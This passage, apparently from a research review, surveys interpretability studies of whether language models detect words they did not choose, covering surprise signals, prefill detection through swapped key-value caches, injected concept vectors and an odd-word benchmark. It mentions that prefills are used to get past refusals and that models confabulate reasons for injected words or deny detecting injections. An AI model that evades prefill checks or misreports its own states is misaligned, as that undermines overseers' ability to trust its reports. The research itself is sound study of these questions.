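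The same heads seemed to check sums. For "18+5=23?", the heads at "23" compared a feature for numbers that go up in fives with the "5" in the question. When "6" replaced the "5", the contributions to the scores changed sign. Again, the researchers found no clear evidence that the network first computed the total.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey suggests that these heads might detect unintended words. He proposes that the query represents the word in the reply and the key represents the word that the model's earlier activations had predicted.

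A toy example with the five fruits shows how this could work. Suppose the score between a fruit and "the" equals the logit that the fruit had at "the", and the only other position has a fixed score of 2. The head then puts a weight of 0.73 on "the" if the fruit is "apple", 0.27 if it is "pear" and 0.05 if it is "quince". If the value at "the" carries a vector meaning "expected", the head writes a strong signal after "apple" and a weak one after "pear". A discordance head, with the signs of all the scores reversed, would put a weight of 0.27 on "the" after "apple", 0.73 after "pear" and 0.95 after "quince".

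This toy head responds to the logit of "pear", not its probability. If the logit of "apple" were 10 instead of 3, the head would give "pear" the same weight, but the surprisal of "pear" would rise from 2.45 to 9.0 nats. To tell these cases apart, the network would also need information such as the logit of the top token or the sum that the softmax divides by. In Llama-3.1-8B, the state has 4,096 entries and each layer has 32 heads, which normally leaves 128 entries for each query and key. One head can therefore compare broad properties but cannot store a separate logit for each of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary, so an accurate surprisal would need many heads.

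Kamath and colleagues call their conclusion preliminary. It rests on a few prompts in one model, and they generally don't expect a head that has one role on a prompt to have only that role across a wider range of text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced an interactive tool for investigating heads, similar to displays of how other network components respond across the full range of data. It could help show whether concordance heads check agreement in general.

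The banana experiment also differs from Lindsey's proposal because both sides of its comparison come from words in the text, "banana" and "yellow", whereas one side in the proposal is a prediction that never appeared in the text. Kamath and colleagues found no sign that the network predicts the right colour first, so the attention heads they describe show how a network could judge a word without having predicted it.

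### Reading the prediction or working it out again

Lindsey describes two ways for a model to estimate how likely it was to produce a word. It can read the prediction it made earlier, or it can recompute the likelihood from the words without using that prediction. For "pear", recomputation would happen at the position of "pear" or later. Attention would gather information from "My", "favourite" and "fruit", and the layers would then assess whether "pear" fits.

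Both routes use the cache, but they rely on keys and values from different layers. Early layers hold mostly the words, and later layers increasingly hold the prediction. Lindsey points out that there is a spectrum between the two routes, since attention can read any stage from the raw input to the nearly finished prediction.

Recomputation and reading the stored prediction may also give different results. Recomputation could rate "pear" highly because pears are common and popular. The stored prediction would show that this network, in this context, made "apple" 7.4 times as likely as "pear". Reading it would therefore count as privileged access in Song and colleagues' sense, whereas an observer with another model could do something similar to recomputation.

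Recomputation can start earlier than reading the prediction because it needs only the words, which are available from the first layer. This leaves many layers to assess them. Reading the prediction saves work but is only useful once that prediction is informative.

Lindsey gives a reason why training might produce either mechanism. Whether recent tokens were likely helps predict how uncertain the following text will be. A base model processing a garbled passage, for instance, does better if it spreads its probabilities more widely after the first few odd words. Reading the stored prediction could also help a post-trained model detect prefills, which people often use to get around refusals.

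### The surprise signal in Llama-3.1-70B

Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for a signal of this kind in Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers. They ran the model over text and recorded each token's surprisal under the model's prediction at the previous position. They then binned the layer 21 states by that surprisal and averaged the states in each bin.

The averages formed a curve ordered from the least to the most surprising tokens. The researchers found similar curves for entropy and for running averages of surprise and entropy, both in the base model on web text and in the post-trained model on its own replies, though the two sets of curves ran in different directions. The directions also differed when the researchers kept the model and chat format fixed and compared its own replies with replies from Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. The paper is less clear about whether the shapes match. On a measure where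 1 means the same shape, the main text reports 0.2 to 0.5, while the appendix reports at least 0.79 at layer 21 for six of eight quantities.

An ordered curve does not prove that the network computed surprisal. Rare words are more surprising on average than common ones, so a layer that encoded only word frequency could also produce such a curve. The researchers therefore tested whether surprising tokens change what the network does next.

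They first let the base model continue web text at different temperatures. At a temperature of 1, the entropy of its predictions stayed roughly flat as the text went on. At lower temperatures it fell, and at a high temperature it rose. This is probably because low-temperature sampling gives the model tokens that are less surprising than its predictions imply, and high-temperature sampling gives it more surprising ones. But text sampled at a low temperature also tends to repeat itself, which would reduce entropy even without a surprise signal.

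A more controlled experiment held the context fixed. The network computed its probabilities, with entropy $H$, and the researchers appended a single token of a chosen rank, with surprisal $S$. They then measured the entropy $H'$ of the prediction that followed. They did this for 20 ranks, from the most likely token to improbable ones. In one example, the model had been about to write "were", and they also tried "lived" and "built". There were 20 chat prompts for the post-trained model and 50 passages of web text for each of the post-trained and base models. A straight line fitted the results approximately:

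$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S - H}{H} + b .$$

The term $S - H$ is the token's excess surprisal, so the slope $a$ describes how strongly a token more surprising than expected raises the next entropy. The slope was similar in all three conditions. The intercept $b$ is the relative change in entropy after a token exactly as surprising as expected. The intercept was close to zero on web text for both models and strongly negative in the chat condition.

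Multiplying by $H$ gives $H' \approx (1 + b)H + a(S - H)$. In the fruit example, $H = 1.00$. If $a$ is 0.3 and $b$ is zero, the next entropy is 0.84 nats after "apple" and 1.44 after "pear". If $b$ is −0.4 instead, the values are 0.44 and 1.04. Over many draws at a temperature of 1 the excess averages zero, so the average entropy stays the same when $b$ is zero and falls by 40 per cent when $b$ is −0.4.

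The equation cannot hold at every step of a reply. With $b$ at −0.4, ten ordinary tokens in a row would cut the entropy to 0.6 per cent of its starting value, but chat replies still have occasional positions where several words are likely. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured the chat condition only at the end of the prompt, where the appended token is the first of the reply. A reply can begin in many ways, but its first word often makes the rest of the opening predictable. The negative $b$ may therefore come partly from this position and partly from the chat format. Measuring the same quantity in the middle of chat replies would help separate the two effects.

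Another weakness is that both sides of the equation divide by $H$, so pooling contexts with very different entropies can create a correlation between the two sides even if surprise has no effect. The pattern is more convincing if it holds within each context, where $H$ is constant and only the appended token varies.

An improbable word might raise entropy for ordinary reasons. "The capital of France is" has one likely continuation, but if the next word is "surprisingly", almost anything can follow. To test whether the internal signal itself has an effect, the researchers used steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the network's activations during the run. They kept the tokens the same and shifted the activations in layers 0 to 39 towards the average for each surprisal bin, by half the distance between that bin and the overall average. Steering towards the high-surprise bins raised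 the entropy of the output and steering towards the low-surprise bins lowered it, by roughly the size of the bin's own value.

Steering towards low surprise made the network more certain, which is fairly strong evidence that the direction matters. Almost any large disturbance could make a network less certain, but a random one is unlikely to make it more certain.

Steering along the directions for entropy had almost no effect. The researchers used 20 bins that spanned 0.93 nats of entropy, but the output entropy changed by only 0.04 nats on chat text and 0.06 on web text. The slopes of output entropy against the target were 0.011 and 0.035, whereas they would be near 1 if the direction controlled the output. The network apparently carries information about how uncertain its prediction will be without using that information to set the uncertainty.

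The two steering tests used different layers and strengths, so the contrast between their results is less exact than it appears. For entropy, the researchers steered 17 layers, from 4 to 20, by 1.5 times the distance to each bin. For surprise, they steered 40 layers by half the distance. Layers 21 to 39 may matter more than the earlier ones, and a fairer comparison would use the same layers and strength for both tests.

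### Lower entropy on a model's own text

Such a surprise signal would affect how a model processes another model's text. Suppose a second model has the same probabilities for the five fruits, but with those of "apple" and "pear" swapped. The first model's surprisal at fruits sampled by the second averages 2.10 nats, which is 1.10 above the first model's entropy. The excess averages zero on fruits that the first model samples itself. If excess surprisal raises later entropy, the first model should be less certain when it continues the other model's text.

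To separate the effect of authorship from those of subject and formatting, Asvin G. and Lindsey gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct replies to the same 20 questions, such as what causes earthquakes, from itself and from four other post-trained models. Its entropy was lowest on its own replies, whether they presented the text as the assistant's turn, as the user's turn or without any chat format. Presenting the text as the assistant's turn lowered entropy further. The base model's entropy barely differed between authors.

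To check whether Llama's replies were simply easier to predict than those of the other models, the researchers had each of the five models read the replies of all five. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own replies. If authorship made no difference and the five results were independent, the chance of this would be about one in 3,000.

The gap grew with model size, from close to zero at about 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. Each size had only two or three models, from different developers, so differences in training may account for some of the trend. Llama's median was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 on web text. That difference is much larger than the gap, which suggests that most of it came from subject and formatting. The comparison is rough because the Llama figure is a difference between medians and the gap is a difference between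 averages.

More surprisingly, the effect appeared only after pretraining. OLMo-3 32B has published checkpoints from several stages of training, and its base model showed essentially no gap. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example replies, its entropy was lower on its own text than on other models' text in the assistant's turn, but higher in the other two formats. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two given replies, extended the effect to all formats, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers widened the gap.

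Neither of the first two methods requires a model to learn from text it has sampled itself. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that training on assistant replies makes the model more confident in that role, so its replies contain more low-surprisal tokens, and that the mechanism already in the base model responds to these by lowering entropy further.

Surprise may not fully explain why each model is least uncertain on its own text. Each of the five models was still least uncertain on its own text when a system prompt told them all to act as a pirate. When the researchers varied the personas Llama used for writing and reading, entropy was lowest when the two matched, and lowest of all when both were the ordinary assistant. Asvin G. and Lindsey think that both likelihood and familiarity from training contribute. Ackerman and Panickssery's *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition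 Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2025) also points towards familiarity. The post-trained model, unlike its base model, could reliably tell its own outputs from human ones, probably by drawing on its experience with those outputs during post-training.

An unexpected opening also raised entropy well beyond the next token. The researchers asked Llama to think of a food and prefilled the start of a reply about haggis. They compared this with the same opening after a request to describe haggis, when the model would have written those words anyway. According to the figure and the abstract, entropy over tokens 6 to 300 was higher after the unexpected opening in all eight subjects they tried, though one sentence in the main text gives the opposite result. The pattern reversed for the base model, perhaps because the opening settled which food to write about, which the vague request had left open.

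### Where the signal comes from

These experiments are consistent with both routes to a surprise signal. Appending "pear" instead of "apple" would increase surprise whether the model compares the token with its stored prediction or assesses the sentence afresh. Steering shows what the signal does, but not how the network produced it. Asvin G. and Lindsey say they have not worked out how the model determines whether text is its own, and that it may use style, persona and cached intentions together. They also do not know how the surprise representation changes the output entropy.

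The depth of the signal is a weak clue. The curves were already ordered at layer 21 of 80, where attention can read only about the first quarter of the computation at the preceding position. If the large model forms predictions as late as the small ones do, the prediction stored by that layer is still rough. That favours recomputation, or a signal that at first reflects only broad mismatches, such as a noun where a verb should be, and might become more precise in later layers. The evidence would also fit a layer that encodes how rare the word is without encoding surprise.

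A direct test would keep every token the same and alter only the prediction. From some middle layer onwards, researchers could replace the cached keys and values of "the" with those from a context in which "pear" was likely, such as a sentence about perry. Earlier layers would keep the originals, so the network could still read the original sentence at "pear". If the surprise signal at "pear" dropped, the network must have been reading the stored prediction, and if it stayed the same, the network must have used the words.

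The result could be hard to interpret if the network has several ways to compute the same thing. Kamath and colleagues observed that when one attention head stops attending to a position, heads in later layers sometimes start to do so. When they prevented this, they needed fewer than half as many heads to produce the same effect. A test that disabled a few concordance heads and found the surprise signal intact would therefore not rule those heads out as its source. Asvin G. and Lindsey swapped cached keys and values for a different purpose, to study what the model reports about a prefill when asked. They found that those reports do not use the surprise representation.

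It is also unclear whether the findings apply to newer models. Most of the detailed work used Llama-3.1-70B, and Asvin G. and Lindsey acknowledge that the other models in the comparisons were well behind the most capable ones. Outsiders can repeat these measurements on any newer model with public weights, but only the developer can read a closed model's activations.

The questions in the study were simple, and each reply had a single author. Many current systems work on long tasks in which the model's own words alternate with search results, program output and the contents of files. The model did not generate the inserted text, so many of its tokens would be surprising to the model. If surprise raises entropy over hundreds of tokens, as the haggis result suggests, a long file could make the model's next reply more random. Asvin G. and Lindsey did not test this, and they do not know how such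 frequent alternation affects a model's recognition of its own text.

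## Whether models consult stored predictions when asked if they meant a word

A model asked whether it meant to write "pear" could draw on activations stored before the word appeared, or it could reread the conversation and judge whether "pear" fits. Its answer rarely shows which it did. If a chatbot replies "trumpets" to a sentence about a ticking clock, anyone can tell from the transcript that something went wrong, so the model could say the word was a mistake without using those stored activations. To find out whether the activations matter, researchers change them while keeping every token the same, and check whether the answer changes.

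### Making Claude accept a word it did not choose

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey gave Anthropic's Claude models a sentence such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly" and asked for the word it brought to mind. He prefilled a randomly chosen word in place of the model's own answer, then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Models typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

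Lindsey then tried to make the models accept the word. To get a vector for "bread", he asked the model to tell him about bread and recorded its activations at the last position before the reply. He then subtracted the average of activations recorded the same way for 100 other words, which left a direction specific to bread. The model was about to talk about bread at that position, so the vector probably encodes something like a plan to mention bread as well as the concept itself.

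He added the vector to the activations at the sentence's positions, before the prefilled word. In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 then accepted "bread" as its own and made up a reason why the sentence had brought bread to mind, but the reason was so odd that the model backed away from it. In a second example, the made-up reason was more plausible, and the model stood by it.

Lindsey measured the effect on 50 random pairings of a sentence and a word. The apology rate is the share of replies in which the model disavowed the word. The model wrote replies of at most 20 tokens at temperature 1, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the model had claimed the word. Lindsey did not count a reply as an apology if the model claimed the word and then retreated, as in the bread example, so the measure is slightly biased toward showing the effect.

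| Vector added | Where | Effect on Opus 4.1's apology rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | Baseline |
| The prefilled word's | The sentence | Fell, for a range of layers near the middle |
| A random other word's | The sentence | No similar fall |
| The prefilled word's | The question that followed the reply | No similar fall |

The model says it meant the prefilled word only if the vector added to its activations matches that word. A random word's vector does not have this effect, so disturbing the activations does not simply make the model more agreeable. The vector also has to be present before the prefilled word, since a model that had "bread" in its activations only while answering the question still disavowed the word.

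Lindsey also checked that the model could copy out the sentence while the vector was present, so the vector had not simply overwritten the text. The vector may have changed a stored plan, or it may have made the clock sentence seem more related to bread, so that the model judged afresh that the word fitted. Either way, the answer depended on activations that do not appear in the transcript. Adding the vector only at the last position before the reply, where the network predicts the word, would help distinguish these explanations.

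### The layer that matters

The apology rate fell most when Lindsey added the vector slightly past the middle of the network. Adding it about two thirds of the way through had no effect, although that layer had worked best in his other experiments on detecting and naming injected concepts.

One of those experiments used the same sentences and the same request for a word, but let the model answer. With the vector added two thirds of the way through the model's layers, Opus 4.1 tended to name the injected word or a related one, and it could still copy out the sentence. Injecting the vector at that layer must therefore have made "bread" a more likely answer. Yet when Lindsey prefilled "bread" and added the vector at the same layer, the model still disavowed the word. If the model had consulted the probability it gave to "bread", it should have accepted the word more often.

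The order of computation may explain the difference between layers. A vector added after a given layer can affect later positions only through the keys and values of the layers above it. If the attention heads that check a reply against earlier activations sit between the halfway point and the two-thirds point, a vector added at two thirds cannot affect them, though it can still influence the next word. The vectors also differ from layer to layer, so some of the difference may come from how well each one captures its concept.

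### Differences between Claude models

Lindsey compared nine public Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1. For each, he recorded the largest drop in the apology rate across all the layers and injection strengths he tried. The drops were largest for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, but the rate also fell for many of the others.

Picking the largest fall makes small effects look bigger than they are. Suppose a model's true apology rate is 90 per cent whatever vector Lindsey adds, and he tries 50 combinations of layer and strength with 50 replies each. The measured rates will have a standard deviation of about 4 points, and the lowest will be about 10 points below the true rate by chance. Lindsey compared each result with the lower of his two control rates, which offsets some of this bias, but the small falls in the weaker models could still be noise. The result for Opus 4.1 is more convincing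 because the fall appears across a continuous range of layers, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

The models also differ in their training data, size and post-training, so the comparison cannot show what made the Opus models different. Lindsey ran the experiments before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they don't cover it or any later model.

### Swapping the stored question

Asvin G. and Lindsey ran a related experiment on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with the same eight pairs of prompts from their haggis test. Each pair had an open request, to think of a food, for example, and a specific one, to describe haggis. The other pairs covered sports, chemical elements, art forms, technologies, historical figures, philosophers and inventions. Both prompts in a pair had the same number of tokens, so the researchers could replace the keys and values cached for one with those cached for the other,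 position by position.

They first showed that the model largely settles on a topic before it writes anything. They sampled 50 replies to each open request, at a temperature of 1, from the post-trained model and from its base model. In all eight subjects, the post-trained model's replies covered fewer topics than the base model's, and its most common topic made up a larger share of the replies. When nearly every reply names the same food, random draws have little influence on the choice, so the activations at the end of the request must already determine most of it.

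In the main experiment, a system prompt told the model there was a 50 per cent chance that researchers had written the beginning of its reply. The model had to answer the user, examine its answer for signs of this, and end with a verdict of "prefilled" or "not prefilled". When the researchers prefilled an answer, they used the first few words of the model's own greedy reply to that prompt. For example, they used "Haggis is" when the user asked the model to think of a food.

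They then used the swap to cause mistakes in both directions:

- To cause a false alarm, they let the model answer the open request freely. Without a swap, it correctly gave the verdict "not prefilled". When they replaced the request's keys and values with those of the specific prompt, the verdict changed to "prefilled" in 8 of 8 subjects.
- To hide a real prefill, they put "Haggis is" at the start of the answer to the open request. Without a swap, the model gave the "prefilled" verdict a probability between 0.56 and 0.99, depending on the subject. With the specific prompt's keys and values in place, this fell below 0.01 in four subjects and to 0.16 for chemical elements.

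The researchers tried starting the swap at several points in the text, and the 8 of 8 result means that at least one starting point worked in each subject. Starting from the first token of the reply worked in 5 of 8. The test of hidden prefills covered only the five subjects in which short prefills had reliably triggered detection, so the 5 of 5 result excludes the three harder subjects.

The timing of the swap is more informative than the counts. The swap still changed the verdict when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, as the model began to examine it. By then the network had computed the activations for every word of the answer from the original request, so only later positions could read the swapped entries. The model must therefore compare the request with the answer at least partly when it is about to report on the answer, rather than relying only on a mark the network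 left on the odd words as it processed them.

### Outside the surprise directions

Asvin G. and Lindsey had found that a surprise signal in the same model raises entropy after an improbable token, and this signal seemed an obvious candidate for how the model detects prefills. To test this, they computed what attention adds to the state at each layer with the original keys and values, and again with the swapped ones. They divided the difference between the two results into a part that lies along the directions for surprise and entropy, and the remainder.

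Adding back only the surprise and entropy part left the verdict as it had been without a swap, while adding only the remaining part produced the full effect. The remaining part makes up much more of the activation space, so it is unremarkable that the surprise part alone did nothing. The stronger finding is that removing the surprise part did not reduce the effect. The MLPs in later layers could still have built a surprise signal from the remaining part, so the test shows what the swap carries but not how that leads to the verdict.

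These results suggest that the model has at least two ways of responding to text it did not choose. One changes how uncertain it is about the next words as it reads, and another produces its answer when someone asks whether it meant a word. A model could therefore become less certain after reading an inserted word and still claim to have meant it.

### What the swap replaces

The swap changes more than any stored plan, because the keys and values cached for "Describe haggis" include those from the early layers, which mostly hold the words of the prompt. After the swap, later positions process a conversation in which the user seems to have asked about haggis and received an answer about some other food. A person reading that conversation would also suspect that somebody had tampered with the answer. In the opposite case, a request to describe haggis followed by "Haggis is" looks normal. The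 swap would have had both effects even if the model stored no plan and only compared its answer with the question.

The results without a swap are some evidence against this simpler account. Haggis is a legitimate answer to a request to think of a food, but the model still tended to detect the prefill. It might have compared haggis with the food it had planned. It might also have noticed that such an answer would normally begin by announcing a choice, as its own did in one of the paper's transcripts. Replacing the keys and values only from the middle layers upwards would leave the words of the request mostly intact and mainly change what the model had computed from them.

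Lindsey's experiment is less open to this objection because it adds one vector in the middle of the network and leaves the earlier layers unchanged. The swap has the advantage of using activations that the model produces by itself, whereas an injected vector may create a state that no ordinary text would produce. Each experiment partly makes up for the other's weakness, though they were run on different models.

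The model's explanations are a poor guide to which comparison it makes. The system prompt suggested looking for unnatural phrasing, a change of style or an opening in somebody else's voice, but did not mention the topic. In the transcript of a prefilled answer about the colour blue, the model wrote that its first sentence was more poetic than usual. But the swap changed verdicts without altering a word of the answer, so the answer's style cannot explain the different verdicts.

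### A planned topic is not a probability

Both experiments compared a reply with a word or topic the model had stored earlier. Neither tested whether the model could distinguish a word it had given a probability of 0.5 from one it had given 0.05. The experiments substituted words that were either chosen at random, such as "trumpets" after a ticking clock, or taken from a different topic. Real sampling usually produces much subtler departures, such as "pear" where "apple" was more likely.

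A toy calculation shows why a check against a plan could miss these. Suppose each word has a vector of length 1, any two different fruits have a dot product of 0.6, and "trumpet" has a dot product of 0 with every fruit. Suppose also that the plan stored before "My favourite fruit is the" is completed is the average of the five fruit vectors, weighted by their probabilities at a temperature of 1. The match between the plan and a fruit $x$ is then

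$$m(x) = p(x) + 0.6\,(1 - p(x)) = 0.6 + 0.4\,p(x) .$$

"Apple" scores 0.85, "pear" 0.63, "quince" 0.60 and "trumpet" 0. If the model accepted any word that scored above 0.5, it would deny having meant "trumpet" but answer that it meant any of the fruits, including "quince", which the sampler picks about once in 86 draws. "Pear" is 7.4 times as likely as "quince" but scores only 0.03 higher. If quinces were slightly more similar to apples than pears are, "quince" would score higher than "pear".

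Lindsey's failed injection at the two-thirds layer also suggests this, since the vector made the word likelier without making the model accept it. If asked "Did you mean to say pear?", a model that works like this could sensibly say whether the word suited its plan, but it would have no accurate basis for saying that the word had a probability of 0.086 or that the sampler had passed over "apple". Researchers could test this directly by measuring an acceptance curve. They could prefill words on the same topic to which the network had given probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, and see whether the apology rate rises steadily as the probability falls.

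### Concepts injected only into the cache

A model can use its cache to answer a question about an earlier word only if it can detect changes in the cache from later positions. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 64 layers. They added a concept's vector to layers 21 to 42 while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, and stored the resulting keys and values. Then they removed the vector and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. They fixed the start of the reply as "The answer is" and measured the probability of "yes".

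The model could not infer the injection from strange things it had written, because the researchers had fixed the first reply in advance. It also could not respond to an ongoing disturbance, because the injection had ended and its only trace was in the cached keys and values.

With a plain prompt, the probability of "yes" was 0.2 per cent without an injection and 0.3 per cent with one. The researchers then added a document that argued that models can introspect, explained how keys and values carry information between positions, and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. This raised the probability of "yes" to 0.8 per cent without an injection and 39.9 per cent with one. Filler text of the same length had only a minor effect under this wording, so the document's length does not explain the increase.

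The document did not help every model. The table shows the accuracy of three of them, averaged over conversations with and without an injection, so a model that always answers "no" scores 50 per cent.

| Model | No document | Document on introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

The wording of the question mattered as much. When the researchers asked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", without mentioning any injection, its accuracy was 68 per cent with no document and 84 per cent with the filler text, the best result of all 24 prompts. When they falsely told it that they had retrained its weights, it did about as well as when they described the injection correctly. The model apparently had some information that a concept had become prominent, but not about how.

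Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also listed nine concepts in shuffled order and asked the model to pick the injected one. They scored the picks by mutual information, which measures how much a pick reveals about the true concept. With nine equally likely concepts, perfect picks would score log<sub>2</sub> 9, or 3.17 bits, and random picks would score 0. With the correct description of the injection, the score rose from 0.61 bits without the document to 1.05 with it, and the best prompt gave 1.66. Under that prompt, the model identified "programming" almost every time but never "cats" or "bread".

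Much of this information never reached the reply. The researchers used the logit lens to read a provisional answer from each layer. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100 per cent around layers 58 to 62, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Post-training may have taught the model to deny such abilities. According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Macar and colleagues found in 2026 that removing the directions linked to refusals from a Gemma model raised its detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, but also raised false alarms from 0 to 7.3 per cent. A model might therefore deny that it can tell whether it meant a word even when the relevant information is present a few layers earlier.

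These results come from strong vectors that researchers added on purpose. When the sampler picks "pear" by chance, nothing unusual happens to the cache at earlier positions. The experiment shows that later positions can detect a large change in stored activations. A model needs this ability to consult its plans, but detecting a large change is much easier than reading an ordinary plan accurately.

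### The attention heads behind a report

By September 2026, researchers had begun to trace how such reports arise. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave a model a list of ten labeled words. They added a concept's vector at one of the ten positions or at none, and the model had to give the label of the affected position or answer "none". The words were the same with or without the vector. The researchers scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not take hints from its own reply.

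Averaged over six sets of labels, Qwen3-4B named the right position 54 per cent of the time, LLaMA-3.1-8B 44 per cent and Gemma-3-12B 66 per cent. Guessing among the positions would give 10 per cent. These figures are for favourable concepts, because the researchers had screened a large vocabulary, kept the 300 concepts that worked best, and tested on 100 of them with new lists of words. The models also gave some false alarms. When there was no injection, LLaMA correctly answered "none" only 63 per cent of the time.

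To find the responsible heads, they took the outputs of selected heads in a run with an injection and put them into a run without one, or the reverse. They found two small groups:

- *Gate heads*, 32 in the middle layers of each model, influence whether the model reports any position. When the researchers restored their outputs to the values from a clean run, the model mostly answered "none" despite the injection.
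- *Router heads*, one or two in a later layer, help to select the position. They attend to the token just after the injected one. When the researchers redirected that attention to another position, the models tended to report that position instead.

The researchers then took the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position in 38 to 40 per cent of trials and the gate heads' position in 3 to 5 per cent.

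This circuit lets a model report whether and where a vector was added. It does not explain how a model would judge whether it meant a word, which would require comparing a word in the reply with an earlier plan, as Lindsey proposed that concordance heads might do. The vectors were also three to six times as large as the activations they were added to, and they were added very early, after the first layer in LLaMA and Gemma and after the fourth in Qwen, whereas a planned word forms much later in the network. The gate heads could still play a part in both tasks, and a simple test would be to restore their outputs while a model answers whether it meant a prefilled word.

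### Bias towards answering yes

Injected vectors may push a model towards "yes" whatever the question. According to Zou and colleagues, a 2025 paper by Hahami and colleagues found that when models answer whether something has changed inside them, part of the effect is a general shift in the logits towards affirmative answers. That shift does not explain the results on harder versions of the task, in which the model has to pick one of ten sentences.

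Counting affirmative answers in Lindsey's experiments would have greatly overstated what the model detected. When he asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, injecting concepts raised the share of affirmative replies from 20 to 42 per cent, but only 2 of the 50 replies hinted at the injected concept. When he explained the experiment, the model detected and named about 20 per cent of the concepts at the best layer, with no false alarms in 100 trials. The same injections did not make it answer "yes" more often to 20 unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater.

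Pearson-Vogel and colleagues ran similar checks with less clear results. The model's answers to obvious questions barely shifted. Its answers to questions it often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 percentage points, and under several prompts they shifted more than its answers to the question about injections. Some of the increase to 39.9 per cent may therefore come from a general effect on answers that the model is unsure of.

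A constant bias towards one answer is less likely to explain the intended-word experiment, because a random word's vector should push the model towards "yes" about as much as the matching word's vector. Such a bias can't explain both results of swapping keys and values, which produced false "prefilled" verdicts in one direction and removed true ones in the other.

### Cues in the text that imitate introspection

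A model may also answer correctly about itself from information that any reader has. Singh and colleagues examined this possibility in experiments by Ji-An and colleagues, who used a model's hidden activations to compute a label for each of many sentences. After seeing some labelled examples, the model could label new sentences better than chance. It could have done this without access to its internal states, because the sentences described good and bad behaviour and the labels largely followed that distinction.

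Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the word embeddings alone, before any layer of the network had processed them. The classifier usually matched or beat the models on labels based on the main directions of variation in the activations. They also built labels from an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to the sentences' meaning, and the models' accuracy fell close to what they would have scored by always giving the most common label.

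The same caution applies to the plain version of Lindsey's question, because any reader would also call "trumpets" an accident after a sentence about a clock. Only the change in the model's answer under an injection is evidence that it uses stored activations.

Singh and colleagues told models that they were obsessed with a concept, and those trials raise a similar doubt about reports of injected thoughts. Zou and colleagues tried a milder textual change, replacing one of their ten words with the concept word without any injection. The models named that position at most 11 per cent of the time, so they rarely mistook a different word for an injected vector. But the ten words were already unrelated, so a new one would hardly have stood out.

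Neither team applied its controls to the intended-word question. A matching control would mention bread a few lines before the sentence about the clock and then prefill "bread". The mention might make the model plan to answer "bread", so accepting the word would not necessarily be a mistake. The researchers would therefore also have to record the probability the network gave "bread" just before the reply. They could then compare conversations where a textual hint raised that probability with ones where an injected vector raised it by the same amount. If the model accepted the word equally often in both, its answer could be following the stored prediction. If it accepted the word only after the hint, it would be relying on the text.

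## How often models notice improbable or substituted words

Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, changed models' text to measure how often they react to an odd word unprompted. Swapping activations under a fixed text can't measure this, though it can reveal what a model's answer depends on. Nineteen open-weight models, with about 2 to 72 billion parameters, answered simple factual questions. Whenever a model wrote "the", the software replaced it with an unrelated word such as "canoe", and the model continued from the altered text.

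### Replacing every "the"

The benchmark pairs each of 100 questions with the names of 100 everyday objects and the phrase "Mandela effect", a term for false memories that many people share, giving 10,100 trials per model. The models used greedy decoding and wrote at most 256 tokens. Nobody warned them about the swap or asked about it, because models tend to answer yes to direct questions about tampering. Cetoli excluded replies that never contained "the", which made up 0 to 15 per cent of the trials, depending on the model.

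The first measure is the change in the model's surprisal after a swap. The software averaged the surprisal of the eight tokens after the swapped word and subtracted the average over an undisturbed answer to the same question. It excluded the swapped word because the model did not choose it. Under greedy decoding, each of the eight tokens is the most likely one at its position, so its surprisal measures how confident the model was in its top choice. If a model usually gives that choice a probability of 0.90, a rise of 0.06 nats lowers the probability to 0.85, and a rise of 0.54 nats lowers it to 0.52. Cetoli computed the change in entropy the same way, using the 20 most likely tokens at each position.

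For the second measure, three language models read each reply and voted on four labels. A reply is "flagged" if it remarks that a word is out of place, "corrected" if it still gives the right answer, and "derailed" if it becomes incoherent or repetitive or fixates on the odd word. It is "switch aware" only if it states that something replaced a word. A reply can have several labels.

Surprisal rose in all 19 models, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats, and entropy rose by 0.16 to 0.92. Depending on the model, 62 to 97 per cent of replies derailed, 1 to 46 per cent flagged the word, and 12 to 48 per cent still gave the right answer. Fewer than 0.1 per cent of all replies said that a word had been replaced, and no model exceeded 1.3 per cent. Replies that mentioned the odd word typically gave a false cause, such as a typo, a joke by the model or a mistake in the user's question. The table shows six of the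 models.

| Model | Flagged | Derailed | Right answer | Rise in surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46% | 76% | 48% | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14% | 82% | 32% | 0.38 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 13% | 97% | 12% | 0.54 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3% | 82% | 28% | 0.40 |
| Phi-4 | 1% | 62% | 48% | 0.30 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 1% | 79% | 36% | 0.06 |

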